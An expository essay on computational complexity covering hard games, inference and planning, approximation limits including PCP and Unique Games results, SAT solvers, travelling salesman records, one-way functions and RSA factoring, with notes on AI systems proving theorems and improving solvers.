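A large number of possible moves does not by itself make a game hard. Fraenkel points out that Nim can have more moves than chess and still has an easy winning strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, a player can find a winning move by writing the sizes in binary as 011, 100 and 101 and looking for columns with an odd number of 1s. Only the middle column is odd, and taking two tokens from the heap of 3 makes it even. A player who leaves every column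 even after each move will win.

Whether positions can recur matters more. In the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Demaine (2012) observes that games without recurring positions are often PSPACE-complete, while games with them are often EXP-complete. For instance, James Storer showed in 1983 that deciding whether White can win chess within k moves is PSPACE-complete if k is polynomial in the size of the board. A fixed fifty-move rule would also put generalised chess in PSPACE, because it ends the game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a game can contain only polynomially many captures and pawn moves.

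The computational complexity of a game can depend on its exact rules. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that Go on an n × n board is PSPACE-hard, and three years later J. M. Robson proved it EXP-complete under Japanese rules, which forbid only the immediate repetition of a position. According to *Lecture 19 Scribe Notes* (Demaine, 2014), a rule against repeating any earlier position makes chess and checkers complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, because players must consider the whole history of the game. Whether the same is true of Go was still an open question when Demaine wrote. In a mailing list post, Bob Hearn traces the common claim that Go is PSPACE-complete to a textbook proof about a modified game that cannot last exponentially long.

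These theorems do not apply to the 8 × 8 chessboard because, like the ordinary checkers board, it has finitely many positions, with at most 13^64, or about 10^71, arrangements of the pieces. They do not rule out a short program that plays perfectly on it. They also concern perfect play from every position, including the strange ones in Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof, so they do not conflict with the success of chess and Go programs against people.

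### Easier cases, and how common they are

The table lists the main results, with a restriction that lowers the difficulty of each task.

| Task | Class | Source of hardness | Easier special case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference in a Bayesian network | NP-hard, as hard as #P | Many paths of influence between variables | Tree-like network: polynomial time |
| STRIPS planning | PSPACE-complete | Operators that can undo conditions, so plans can be very long | Positive preconditions and one postcondition per operator: polynomial time |
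| Control with a partly hidden state and a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | One policy has to suit many possible hidden states | Fully visible state: polynomial time |
| Long-horizon control with a compact simulator | EXP-complete | Exponentially many states and steps | States listed one by one: polynomial time |
| Chess, or Go under Japanese rules, on an n × n board | EXP-complete | Recurring positions, so games can be very long | Polynomial limit on moves: PSPACE |

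Bylander argued that theories that require intractable computations cannot explain intelligence, because no creature has time to carry them out. If that is right, people and animals must either solve special cases of intractable problems or settle for imperfect solutions.

For inference, the best-understood special case is a network shaped like a tree. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 after a rainy day and 0.2 after a dry one. If p is the chance of rain on one day, the chance on the next is 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p), so we can find the chance of rain in 50 days with 50 short calculations, instead of adding up the probabilities of all 2^49 histories of the days in between. Judea Pearl's algorithm extends this idea to any network with at most one path between any two variables.

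*Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets* analyses a way to use Pearl's algorithm on networks with loops. The method fixes the values of enough variables to break every loop, runs the algorithm once for each combination of values, and combines the results. Ten yes-or-no variables require 1,024 runs, but 50 require about 10^15. Finding the best set of variables is NP-hard, though Suermondt and Cooper give a fast method for finding a small one.

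Treewidth, w, is a more general measure of how far a network is from a tree. Exact inference with n yes-or-no variables takes time roughly proportional to n × 2^w. It is manageable on a 20 × 20 grid, which has a treewidth of about 20, but infeasible on a 100 × 100 grid. Kwisthout's *Treewidth and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations* reports that theory and experience both suggest low treewidth is usually essential for exact inference. The theory assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so only the experience still counts as evidence. Models of speech or of a moving object are often close to chains, which have low treewidth. A medical network in which hundreds of diseases share symptoms usually has too many loops for exact inference.

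The difficulty depends on the network's conditional probabilities as well as its shape. The encoding of 3-SAT relies on tables of 0s and 1s, and Huggins notes that a fast randomised algorithm can approximate the answer if no conditional probability is too extreme.

The easy cases of planning are narrower. In the blocks world, a standard test problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, a robot can always unstack every block and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Bylander shows that a slightly modified version fits the restriction in the table, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even there. Many ordinary actions break the restriction. For example, driving a van from one town to another changes two conditions at once. Bylander found the results discouraging for planners meant to work in any domain.

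Limiting the length of plans is a more realistic restriction. An agent cannot carry out a plan of 2^50 steps, so it loses little by ignoring plans that long. If it considers only STRIPS plans of polynomial length, a program can check each one step by step in polynomial time, so the problem drops from PSPACE to NP.

Littman and colleagues make a similar argument for considering only plans that are short enough to write down when the world includes chance events. If the world is described compactly, evaluating a fixed sequence of actions means counting the random outcomes in which it succeeds, which is about as hard as #P. Finding a good sequence also requires searching through the possible sequences. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the problem of finding small policies in partly hidden worlds in the same class. These problems are probably easier than PSPACE-complete ones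 but harder than NP-complete ones.

The EXP-completeness results for control and games, in which a single agent or two opponents see the whole state, establish hardness without any unproved assumption. But they rely on interactions that can last for exponentially many steps, which is too long for anyone to finish. With a polynomial limit on the number of steps, these problems fall into PSPACE, and nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE lies outside P. The hardness of these shorter interactions therefore depends on conjectures such as P ≠ PSPACE.

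Teams are an exception when their agents share a goal but have separate observations and cannot exchange them. Finding the best joint policy for such a team is NEXP-complete, even if there are fewer steps than states. Since P ≠ NEXP is a theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem. A planner for a single agent can consider one history of observations at a time and reuse the memory, as in the game of quantified formulas. In a team, the best action after one agent's history depends on what the others would do after each of theirs, so the planner has to fit together exponentially many choices at once. If the agents can pool their observations, the planner can avoid this by treating them as one agent.

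## How close to the best answer can a fast algorithm get?

NP-hard problems vary widely in how close a fast algorithm can get to the best answer. For some, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within 1% of the best answer on every input, or within 0.1% if it runs for longer. For others, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee anything better than a random guess, unless P = NP. The difference matters because the exact optimum is rarely necessary. A delivery company would be happy with routes 1% longer than the shortest possible.

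An algorithm for a maximisation problem has approximation ratio α if, on every input, its solution's value is at least α times the best possible. For minimisation problems the ratio is above 1, so a ratio of 1.5 means at most 50% more than the minimum. Harsha and Charikar (2010) point out in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* that the optimum is itself NP-hard to compute, which makes it difficult to compare a solution with the optimum directly. Researchers usually compare the solution instead with an easily computed number that the optimum cannot beat.

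### Coin flips and MAX-3SAT

In MAX-3SAT, the aim is to satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible. Suppose every clause contains three different variables. Only one of the eight settings of those variables makes the clause false, so if we set every variable by a fair coin flip, each clause is true with probability 7/8. Averages add up even when clauses share variables, so a random assignment satisfies an average of 7m/8 out of m clauses. No assignment satisfies more than m, so this average is at least 7/8 of the best possible number.

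We can also reach 7/8 without luck, by fixing the variables one at a time and always choosing the value with the higher average. For the formula

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z),

the average at the start is 3 × 7/8 = 2.625. Making x true satisfies the first clause and leaves the other two with two variables each, so the average becomes 1 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 2.5. Making x false gives 3/4 + 1 + 1 = 2.75, which is better. If we then make y true, all three clauses hold. The average before each choice lies midway between the averages after the two options, so the better option never lowers it.

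Håstad (2002), in *Some optimal inapproximability results*, proved that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to guarantee a ratio of 7/8 + ε, even for formulas that some assignment satisfies completely. Coin flips satisfy 87.5% of the clauses on average while ignoring almost everything about the formula, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 87.6%.

### Proofs that a few bits can check

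The NP-completeness of 3-SAT does not by itself imply Håstad's result. The standard translation produces a formula that describes a proof-checking circuit, and only the formula's last clause requires the output to be 1. If no valid proof exists, we can take an invalid one, give every gate its correct value, and violate only that clause. With a million clauses, the optimum is 999,999 instead of a million, and an algorithm with a ratio of 0.99 may satisfy the same number of clauses in both cases. To show that approximation is hard, we need a translation with a gap, meaning that every "no" instance becomes a formula in which a sizeable fraction of the clauses must fail.

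The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of the early 1990s provides such a translation. The theorem is that every NP problem has a proof format that a randomised program can check by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The program always accepts a correct proof, and accepts any supposed proof of a false statement at most half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to less than one in a million.

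An ordinary proof may contain a single error in a line that the program doesn't read. The new format spreads errors out, and the original construction does this with polynomials. As in the zero test for algebraic circuits, two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere. If the proof is a table of such a polynomial's values, changing one fact in it requires changing nearly the whole table. Random spot checks can also test whether the table is close to a low-degree polynomial.

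To get the gap, we list every check the program might make. It flips a number of coins proportional to log n, so the list has polynomial length. Each check depends on a few bits of the proof, and we can write it as a small group of clauses with those bits among the variables. If the statement is true, some proof passes every check, so all the clauses can be satisfied together. If it is false, every proof fails at least half the checks, and each failed check leaves at least one of its clauses unsatisfied. If each check has 50 clauses, at least 1% of all clauses are then unsatisfied, so an algorithm with a ratio above 0.99 could distinguish the two cases.

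Håstad recounts that the first explicit threshold was 93/94 and that later work lowered it to 77/80. To reach 7/8, he used an encoding called the long code, which records the value of every possible yes-or-no function of a message. The encoding is extremely long, turning three bits into 256, but he applied it only to pieces of constant size. His checker reads three bits of the proof and tests only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. It accepts a correct proof almost always, and a proof of a false statement hardly more than half the time.

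Each of these checks is a linear equation such as x + y + z = 1, where all that matters is whether the sum is odd or even. If all the equations can hold at once, a computer can quickly find a solution by eliminating one variable at a time. If only 99% of them can hold, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 51%, which is just above the half that random values satisfy on average.

The 7/8 follows from this. The equation x + y + z = 1 fails for four of the eight settings of its variables, and each of the clauses (x ∨ y ∨ z), (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z), (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) and (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) rules out one of those four. An assignment that violates the equation therefore violates exactly one of its four clauses, so if about half the equations must fail, about an eighth of the clauses must fail. Håstad needed a further argument for formulas that are completely satisfiable.

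### Max-Cut

The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point to a group by coin flip puts half the links between the groups on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that achieves, on average, at least about 0.878 times the largest number possible.

The algorithm first solves an easier problem, which gives each point an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. A link whose two arrows form an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, finds arrows with the highest total score in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy. Any division into two groups can be represented by pointing one group's arrows in one direction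 and the other's in the opposite direction, so the highest score is at least the size of the largest cut. The algorithm then slices the space in half at random through the origin and groups the points by which side their arrows are on.

For a triangle, the best arrows are 120° apart, so each link scores 3/4 and the total is 2.25. A random slice separates two arrows at angle θ with probability θ/180°, here 2/3, so it cuts two of the three links on average. Two is also the most that any division can cut. In general, the guarantee is the smallest ratio of the separation probability, θ/180°, to the link's score, (1 − cos θ)/2. This minimum is about 0.8786, at an angle of about 134°.

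Håstad showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee a ratio above 16/17, or about 0.941. The catalogue entry *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* still listed the gap between 0.8786 and 0.941 as an open problem in August 2026.

### The Unique Games theorem

Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture in 2002 that would close this gap and many others. It concerns networks in which each point must get one of M labels. Each link has a rule under which the label at one end determines the label at the other. For example, the labels could be the twelve hours on a clock, and a rule could require one point to be five hours ahead of another.

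If all the rules can hold at once, we can easily find a solution by trying each label for one point and following the links from there. This method fails if even 1% of the rules have to be broken, because one bad link makes every label after it wrong. The Unique Games Conjecture is that for every δ > 0 there is a number of labels M for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which at least a fraction 1 − δ of the rules can hold from those in which at most a fraction δ can. With δ = 0.01, this means distinguishing networks in which at least 99% of the rules can hold from those in which at most 1% can.

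Khot and three colleagues showed in 2007 that the conjecture would make the Goemans–Williamson ratio the best possible for Max-Cut. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues recount in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) that Prasad Raghavendra then extended this result to every constraint satisfaction problem. In these problems, each constraint involves a limited number of variables, and the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. MAX-3SAT, Max-Cut and the equations above are examples. If the conjecture is true, the best possible ratio for each such problem is the smallest ratio between the true optimum and the optimum of a version with arrows. One general algorithm comes arbitrarily close to this ratio.

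OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a Lean version. The proof is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to these labelling problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) identifies the main new device as an encoding in which random noise rarely changes the label that a correct encoding represents. The original paper is hard to read, and Gasarch links to a clearer version that Fortnow got from Claude.

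The Max-Cut threshold no longer depends on the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a separate proof, based on older PCP results, that exceeding the Goemans–Williamson ratio is NP-hard. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who also mentions direct proofs for all constraint satisfaction problems.

Another of the direct proofs concerns Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every link of a network. A simple algorithm picks any untouched link, takes both its ends, and repeats. Every solution must contain at least one of those two ends, so the result is at most twice as large as necessary. Ngo (2006) reported in *Hardness of Approximation* that approximating the smallest set within a factor of 1.3606 was known to be NP-hard. OpenAI's proof extends this to every factor below 2, so the simple algorithm is essentially the best possible.

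Raghavendra's theorem doesn't give the value of the best ratio, and his general algorithm is far from practical. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to study formulas with clauses of any length. A random assignment satisfies a clause with one literal only half the time, so short clauses make a ratio of 7/8 harder to reach. The paper shows that the best possible ratio is below 0.8734. The best algorithm with a proven guarantee achieves 0.7968, so the exact threshold is still unknown.

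Max-Cut is slightly easier to approximate on sparse networks. If no point has more than d links, an algorithm by Buhai and colleagues improves on 0.878 by about 1/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. It shifts the random slice a little for each point, depending on its neighbours. The researchers also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can gain much more, unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms.

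### From knapsacks to travelling salesmen

Random values satisfy some fixed fraction of the constraints on average, as long as each constraint can be satisfied on its own. Other optimisation problems vary more widely in how close a fast algorithm can get to the best answer. In the knapsack problem, each item has a size and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set that fits. If the values are small whole numbers, a program can make a table of the least space needed to reach each total value. If they are large, it can round them first.

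Suppose there are 100 items and we can accept a loss of 1%. We divide the highest value into 10,000 equal units and round every value down to a whole number of units. Rounding lowers each item's value by less than one unit, so it lowers the value of any set by less than 100 units, which is 1% of the highest value. If each item fits on its own, the optimum is at least the highest value, so the loss is less than 1% of the optimum. Filling the table then takes about 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. Reducing the loss to 0.1% takes ten times as long.

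A polynomial-time algorithm can also get as close as desired to the shortest travelling salesman tour, which visits every point and returns to the start, if the points lie in a plane. Sanjeev Arora's method divides the plane into smaller and smaller squares and considers only tours that cross each dividing line a limited number of times. In the version that Harsha and Charikar outline, the running time is roughly n^(1/ε) for a relative error of ε. For an error of 1%, that means about n^100 steps, which is polynomial but too slow to be useful.

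For any distances where no detour is shorter than the direct route, a simple method achieves a ratio of 2. It first finds the shortest set of links that connects all the points. This set is no longer than the best tour, because a tour with one link removed still connects all the points. Walking along each link twice, skipping points already visited, gives a tour at most twice as long as the best. Christofides improved the ratio to 1.5 in 1976.

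If distances can be arbitrary, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within a fixed factor of the shortest unless P = NP. Deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits each point once is NP-complete. For a network of 100 points, suppose linked points are 1 apart and all other pairs are a billion apart. The shortest tour then has length 100 if such a round trip exists and more than a billion otherwise. An algorithm whose tours were at most a million times longer than the shortest could still tell these cases apart. The same argument works for any fixed factor if the larger distance is made large enough.

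### Lattices and probabilities

A lattice is the set of points we can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting copies of given vectors. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a target. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (99, 1) generate every point with whole-number coordinates, so the nearest lattice point to (0.4, 0.4) is (0, 0). The obvious method is to write the target as −39.2 times the first vector plus 39.6 times the second and round both multipliers. This gives (60, 1), which is about a hundred times as far from the target as (0, 0). Better generating vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but they become much harder to find as the number of dimensions grows.

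In 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that it is NP-hard to approximate this problem even within a polynomial factor (some fixed power of the number of dimensions). Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists this among ten open problems the model solved. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, points out that the proof does not need a conjecture like Unique Games.

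Approximation can also fail in Bayesian networks, where exact inference is NP-hard. Without observations, we can simulate the network 10,000 times and usually estimate a probability to within about one percentage point. But if we have observations, we can use only the runs that match them, which might be one in 2^100.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this difficulty is unavoidable if P ≠ NP. Always answering 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, but guaranteeing any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard. Suppose an algorithm's answer were always within 0.49 of the true probability. We could run it on a network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, with every clause observed to be true, to estimate the probability that a variable x is true. If the answer is at least 0.5, the true probability is above 0, so some solution has x true. If the answer is lower, the true probability is below 1,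 so some solution has x false. We add that value of x to the observations and repeat for the other variables, which gives a solution if the formula has one.

### What the ratio means for an optimiser

An approximation ratio can look better or worse depending on what we count. When the largest cut contains 99% of a network's links, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm cuts at least about 94% on average. If we count uncut links as errors, however, it can make about six times as many as necessary. Minimising the number of uncut links has the same best solutions as Max-Cut, yet OpenAI proved that approximating this minimum within any constant factor is NP-hard. A good ratio for cut links may therefore be of little use to an optimiser that needs a very low error rate.

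If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm, however well designed, can remove these losses from its guarantee. The guaranteed loss is negligible for the knapsack problem, but there is no useful guarantee for the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances. A guarantee has to cover every input, including the contrived formulas and networks that the reductions produce. On a particular input, an algorithm may do much better, and sometimes it can prove that it has. If the arrows for a network have a total score of 1,000 and a program finds a cut of 970 links, that cut is within 3% of the best possible, although no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this for every network unless P = NP.

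## Why are many NP-hard problems solved every day while ciphers mostly hold?

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up in practice. Real formulas, maps and timetables usually have some structure that a program can exploit, and an occasional failure does little harm. A cipher, by contrast, has to resist attack for nearly every randomly chosen key. Cryptographers therefore need problems that are hard on typical inputs, which is a stronger requirement than NP-hardness.

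### How a SAT solver works

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. Engineers use them to look for errors in chips and software by writing "this design can go wrong" as a formula and searching for a satisfying assignment. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996.

Suppose a long formula includes the clauses

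(¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬c ∨ ¬d ∨ e) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e).

The solver guesses that a and then b are true, and neither guess forces the value of another variable. Next it guesses that c is true. The first clause now forces d to be true, because its other two literals are false, and the second clause then forces e to be true. But the third clause doesn't allow a, d and e all to be true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

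It then works backwards to find the cause. The conflict involves a, d and e. The value of e came from c and d, and the value of d came from a and c, so a and c are enough to cause the conflict. The solver adds the clause (¬a ∨ ¬c) to the formula and jumps back to the point just after it guessed a. This also undoes the guess about b, which had nothing to do with the conflict. The new clause immediately makes c false, and the search continues.

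If the solver had made 20 unrelated guesses between a and c, it would jump back over all of them. Without the learned clause, it might reach the same conflict for each of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of those guesses.

When a conflict occurs before any guesses, the formula has no solution, and the learned clauses together prove it. These proofs can be very long. In *Scaling-up AI Systems*, Selman, Gomes and Williams give an example from 2014 about sequences of +1s and −1s. A solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms in which the sum of every kth term stays between −2 and 2, for any k and any stopping point. It also proved that none of the more than 10^349 sequences of 1,161 terms has this property, and the proof took up 8 gigabytes.

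The best sequential solver in the 2026 SAT Competition solved 276 formulas with a time limit of 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by the research group SAtRes. The group's own parallel solver, Mallob, solved 301 formulas using 800 processor cores for up to 200 seconds per formula. Mallob was allowed 32 times as much processor time but solved only 25 more formulas. Parallel solvers waste some of their time, but the small gain also suggests that the remaining formulas are much harder. The rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* called for 300 to 600 formulas, so even the best solvers may have failed on many of them.

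Solvers can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables partly because, as Selman and colleagues found, a few dozen "backdoor" variables often determine how hard such a formula is. Once these have values, the rest of the formula is easy to solve. Thirty backdoor variables have about a billion combinations of values, which is manageable, and learned clauses exclude most of them.

Clause learning can still fail on formulas that look simple. One such formula states that 21 pigeons can each have their own hole among 20. A person can see by counting that this is impossible. But each clause that a standard solver learns follows from earlier ones by a rule called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for n + 1 pigeons and n holes grow exponentially with n. This lower bound doesn't rely on any unproved hypothesis, but it applies only to resolution.

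A solver can avoid this difficulty by using the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable. The winner of the 2026 sequential track combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that looks for such symmetries and adds clauses to exclude equivalent cases.

### Random formulas

Early experiments suggested that satisfiability was easy on average, but researchers had generated their random formulas in ways that rarely produced hard ones. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested random formulas with exactly three variables per clause and varied the number of clauses. Their program guessed values for variables and worked out the consequences, but did not learn clauses. The amount of search peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable and fell on both sides. Half the formulas had a solution at about the same ratio.

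We can see why by calculating the average number of solutions for 50 variables. A random clause excludes one-eighth of all assignments, so m clauses leave an average of 2^50 × (7/8)^m solutions. With 100 clauses, or two per variable, the average is about 1.8 billion, and almost any sensible series of guesses leads to a solution. With 400 clauses, the average is about seven billionths, and a few guesses are usually enough to produce a contradiction. Near the peak, a formula may have a few solutions or none, and the program often has to make many guesses before it detects a mistake.

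This average stays above 1 until about 5.2 clauses per variable because a few formulas with a great many solutions raise it. Large formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable earlier, near 4.27 clauses per variable.

Formulas above the peak are easier than those at the peak, but they are still hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio in the unsatisfiable range, nearly all random formulas need resolution proofs whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables. A solver that can handle a million variables from a chip design can therefore fail on a random unsatisfiable formula with fewer than a thousand. Satisfiable random formulas can be much easier. In 2002 physicists published survey propagation, a method that estimates how strongly the clauses push each variable towards true or false. It can solve formulas with a million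 variables at 4.2 clauses per variable.

### Tours and proteins

The largest travelling salesman problems with a proven optimal solution come from chip design and maps. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the record for an exact solution as 85,900 "cities", which are locations on a computer chip. David Applegate and colleagues proved in 2006 that their tour of these locations was the shortest, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines. In 2025 William Cook, Keld Helsgaun and colleagues found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that it was the shortest.

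The program that finds a good tour usually starts with a rough one and repeatedly replaces a few links with shorter ones. To prove that no tour is shorter, another program uses linear programming. It gives each possible link a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link, and requires the numbers at every city to add up to 2. It then finds the smallest total length those conditions allow. Every real tour satisfies the conditions, so no tour can be shorter than this total.

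Suppose there are two groups of three cities, with distances of 1 within a group and 10 between groups. If we require only that each city has two links, the smallest total is 6, but this solution is two separate triangles. A tour has to cross between the groups at least twice. When we add that condition, the smallest total is four short links and two long ones, or 24. A tour of this length exists, so that tour is optimal. Large problems need many thousands of such conditions, and the program still has to try both including and excluding some of the links.

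This works well partly because of geometry. The best tour nearly always links a city to one of its close neighbours, so the program can ignore most links. Even if the program hasn't finished proving that a tour is optimal, the lower bound limits how much longer than optimal it can be. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of optimal. Christofides's algorithm guarantees only that a tour is at most 50% longer than optimal.

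Predicting the shapes of proteins relies on a different kind of structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, the chain lies on a grid and has two types of links, one of which avoids water. The aim is to find the fold with the most contacts between water-avoiding links. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that this is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who listed some cases of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems that would slow the growth of AI. But in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

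AlphaFold does not solve the general folding problem that was proved NP-hard. A natural protein has to fold quickly and reliably to be useful to a cell, so evolution tends to remove chains whose best fold is hard to reach. Evolution also leaves clues in related species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close in the folded protein. AlphaFold learned from these patterns and from over a hundred thousand known structures. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

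### Learned heuristics

Language models can try to solve NP-hard problems directly. In 2025 Rishi Hazra and colleagues gave random 3-SAT formulas to several models and found that most did much worse near 4.3 clauses per variable. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, did better there. All of these models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the more lasting finding is that the formulas were hardest for a language model at about the same ratio as for the 1992 program.

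Having a model write or improve a solver is often more efficient. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA used language-model agents to rewrite existing SAT solvers over many rounds, keeping changes that made the solvers faster and left them correct. The resulting programs beat the winners of that year's SAT Competition on the competition's formulas. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

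AI agents can also look for structure that a translation into 3-SAT has hidden. According to SAtRes, Fichte and colleagues presented agents at a workshop in July 2026 to reconstruct the original problem from a plain list of clauses. If this works well, a solver could use facts about the timetable or circuit that are hard to see in the formula. The approach would not help with a formula that has no such structure.

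### One-way functions

Most cryptography needs at least a one-way function, which is a function f that a program can compute in polynomial time but that is hard to invert. If we pick x at random from the n-bit strings and reveal only f(x), any randomised polynomial-time program has a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Negligible means smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c once n is large enough. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate.

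If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, because x is a short proof that f(x) has an inverse, and a fast program could find such an x bit by bit. But P ≠ NP may not guarantee that one-way functions exist. It means only that each fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, and these could be so rare that nobody would pick one by chance.

Even a problem that is hard on typical inputs may not be enough for a cipher, because a cryptographer has to generate a hard instance together with its solution. A random 3-SAT formula comes without one. We could choose an assignment first and then draw only clauses that it satisfies, but these clauses give clues about the assignment. For any three variables, seven sign patterns satisfy the clause, and any given literal agrees with the hidden assignment in four of them and disagrees in three. So if x appears more often than ¬x, the hidden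 value of x is probably "true", which often makes such formulas easier to solve than ordinary random ones.

Nobody has derived one-way functions from P ≠ NP, and there are reasons to think it would be difficult. In 2003 Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan studied a large class of reductions, those that choose all their questions in advance. They showed that these reductions cannot turn NP-hardness into average-case hardness unless a widely believed conjecture about statements that alternate "there is" and "for all" is false.

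However, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if one natural problem is hard on average. The problem is to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a polynomial time limit.

### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists knew at the time. He illustrated them with a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss by setting problems that Gauss cannot solve but whose answers the teacher can explain to the class.

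| World | What is true there | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something with nearly the same effect | Finding a solution is about as easy as checking it |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on typical inputs | Hard instances exist, but the teacher can't generate them efficiently |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, but there are no one-way functions | The teacher can set hard problems but doesn't know the answers |
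| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | People who already share a secret key can communicate privately |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel |

In the first three worlds, a cipher can be secure only if its key is about as long as everything it encrypts. Pessiland is the worst of the five because people there have neither good algorithms nor good ciphers.

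Most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania. Nobody has proved it, and since P versus NP is open, nobody has even excluded Algorithmica.

In Heuristica, typical inputs are easy for *every* distribution that a program can efficiently generate, including products of random primes and random formulas near 4.3 clauses per variable. The success of SAT solvers on timetables and chip designs is little evidence for Heuristica, because these are a small and favourable selection of such inputs.

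The difference between Minicrypt and Cryptomania matters most for AI attacks on cryptography. In symmetric encryption, both parties have the same key, and the designer can scramble the data in any way that the key can reverse. Public-key encryption needs a function that everyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can invert, and known examples come from structured areas of mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that only a handful of suitable problems are known and that too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks. He thinks more hours of intelligent work are less likely to break symmetric ciphers, because they are deliberately messy.

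Digital signatures belong with symmetric ciphers in this classification, although they use public keys. John Rompel proved in 1990 that signatures require only one-way functions. If every signature scheme based on structured mathematics failed, people could still use schemes based on hash functions, which scramble data much as symmetric ciphers do.

### Factoring and RSA

RSA, one of the most widely used public-key systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring. The user picks primes p and q, publishes N = pq and an exponent e, and computes a secret exponent d such that ed leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 40. The exponents e = 3 and d = 27 work because 3 × 27 = 81, which is 2 × 40 + 1. To encrypt the number 2, a sender computes 2³ = 8. To decrypt it, the user computes 8²⁷ and takes the remainder after division by 55, which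 is 2. Anyone who can factor N can find d in the same way.

Factoring is probably not NP-complete. Stated as a yes-or-no question, the problem is whether N has a factor between 2 and k. The full list of prime factors is a short proof of either answer, since a program can multiply the primes, check that they are prime and look at the smallest. If factoring were NP-complete, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most theorists doubt. So a fast factoring algorithm would break RSA without implying that P = NP, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that RSA is secure.

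Factoring records advanced quickly in 2026. Eric Lu factored the 260-digit challenge number RSA-260 on 3 September, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). The previous record, RSA-250, was set in February 2020. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key, the size of RSA-260, is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. PostQuantum.com then reported that the 896-bit number RSA-896 had been factored with Claude's help only 16 days after RSA-260.

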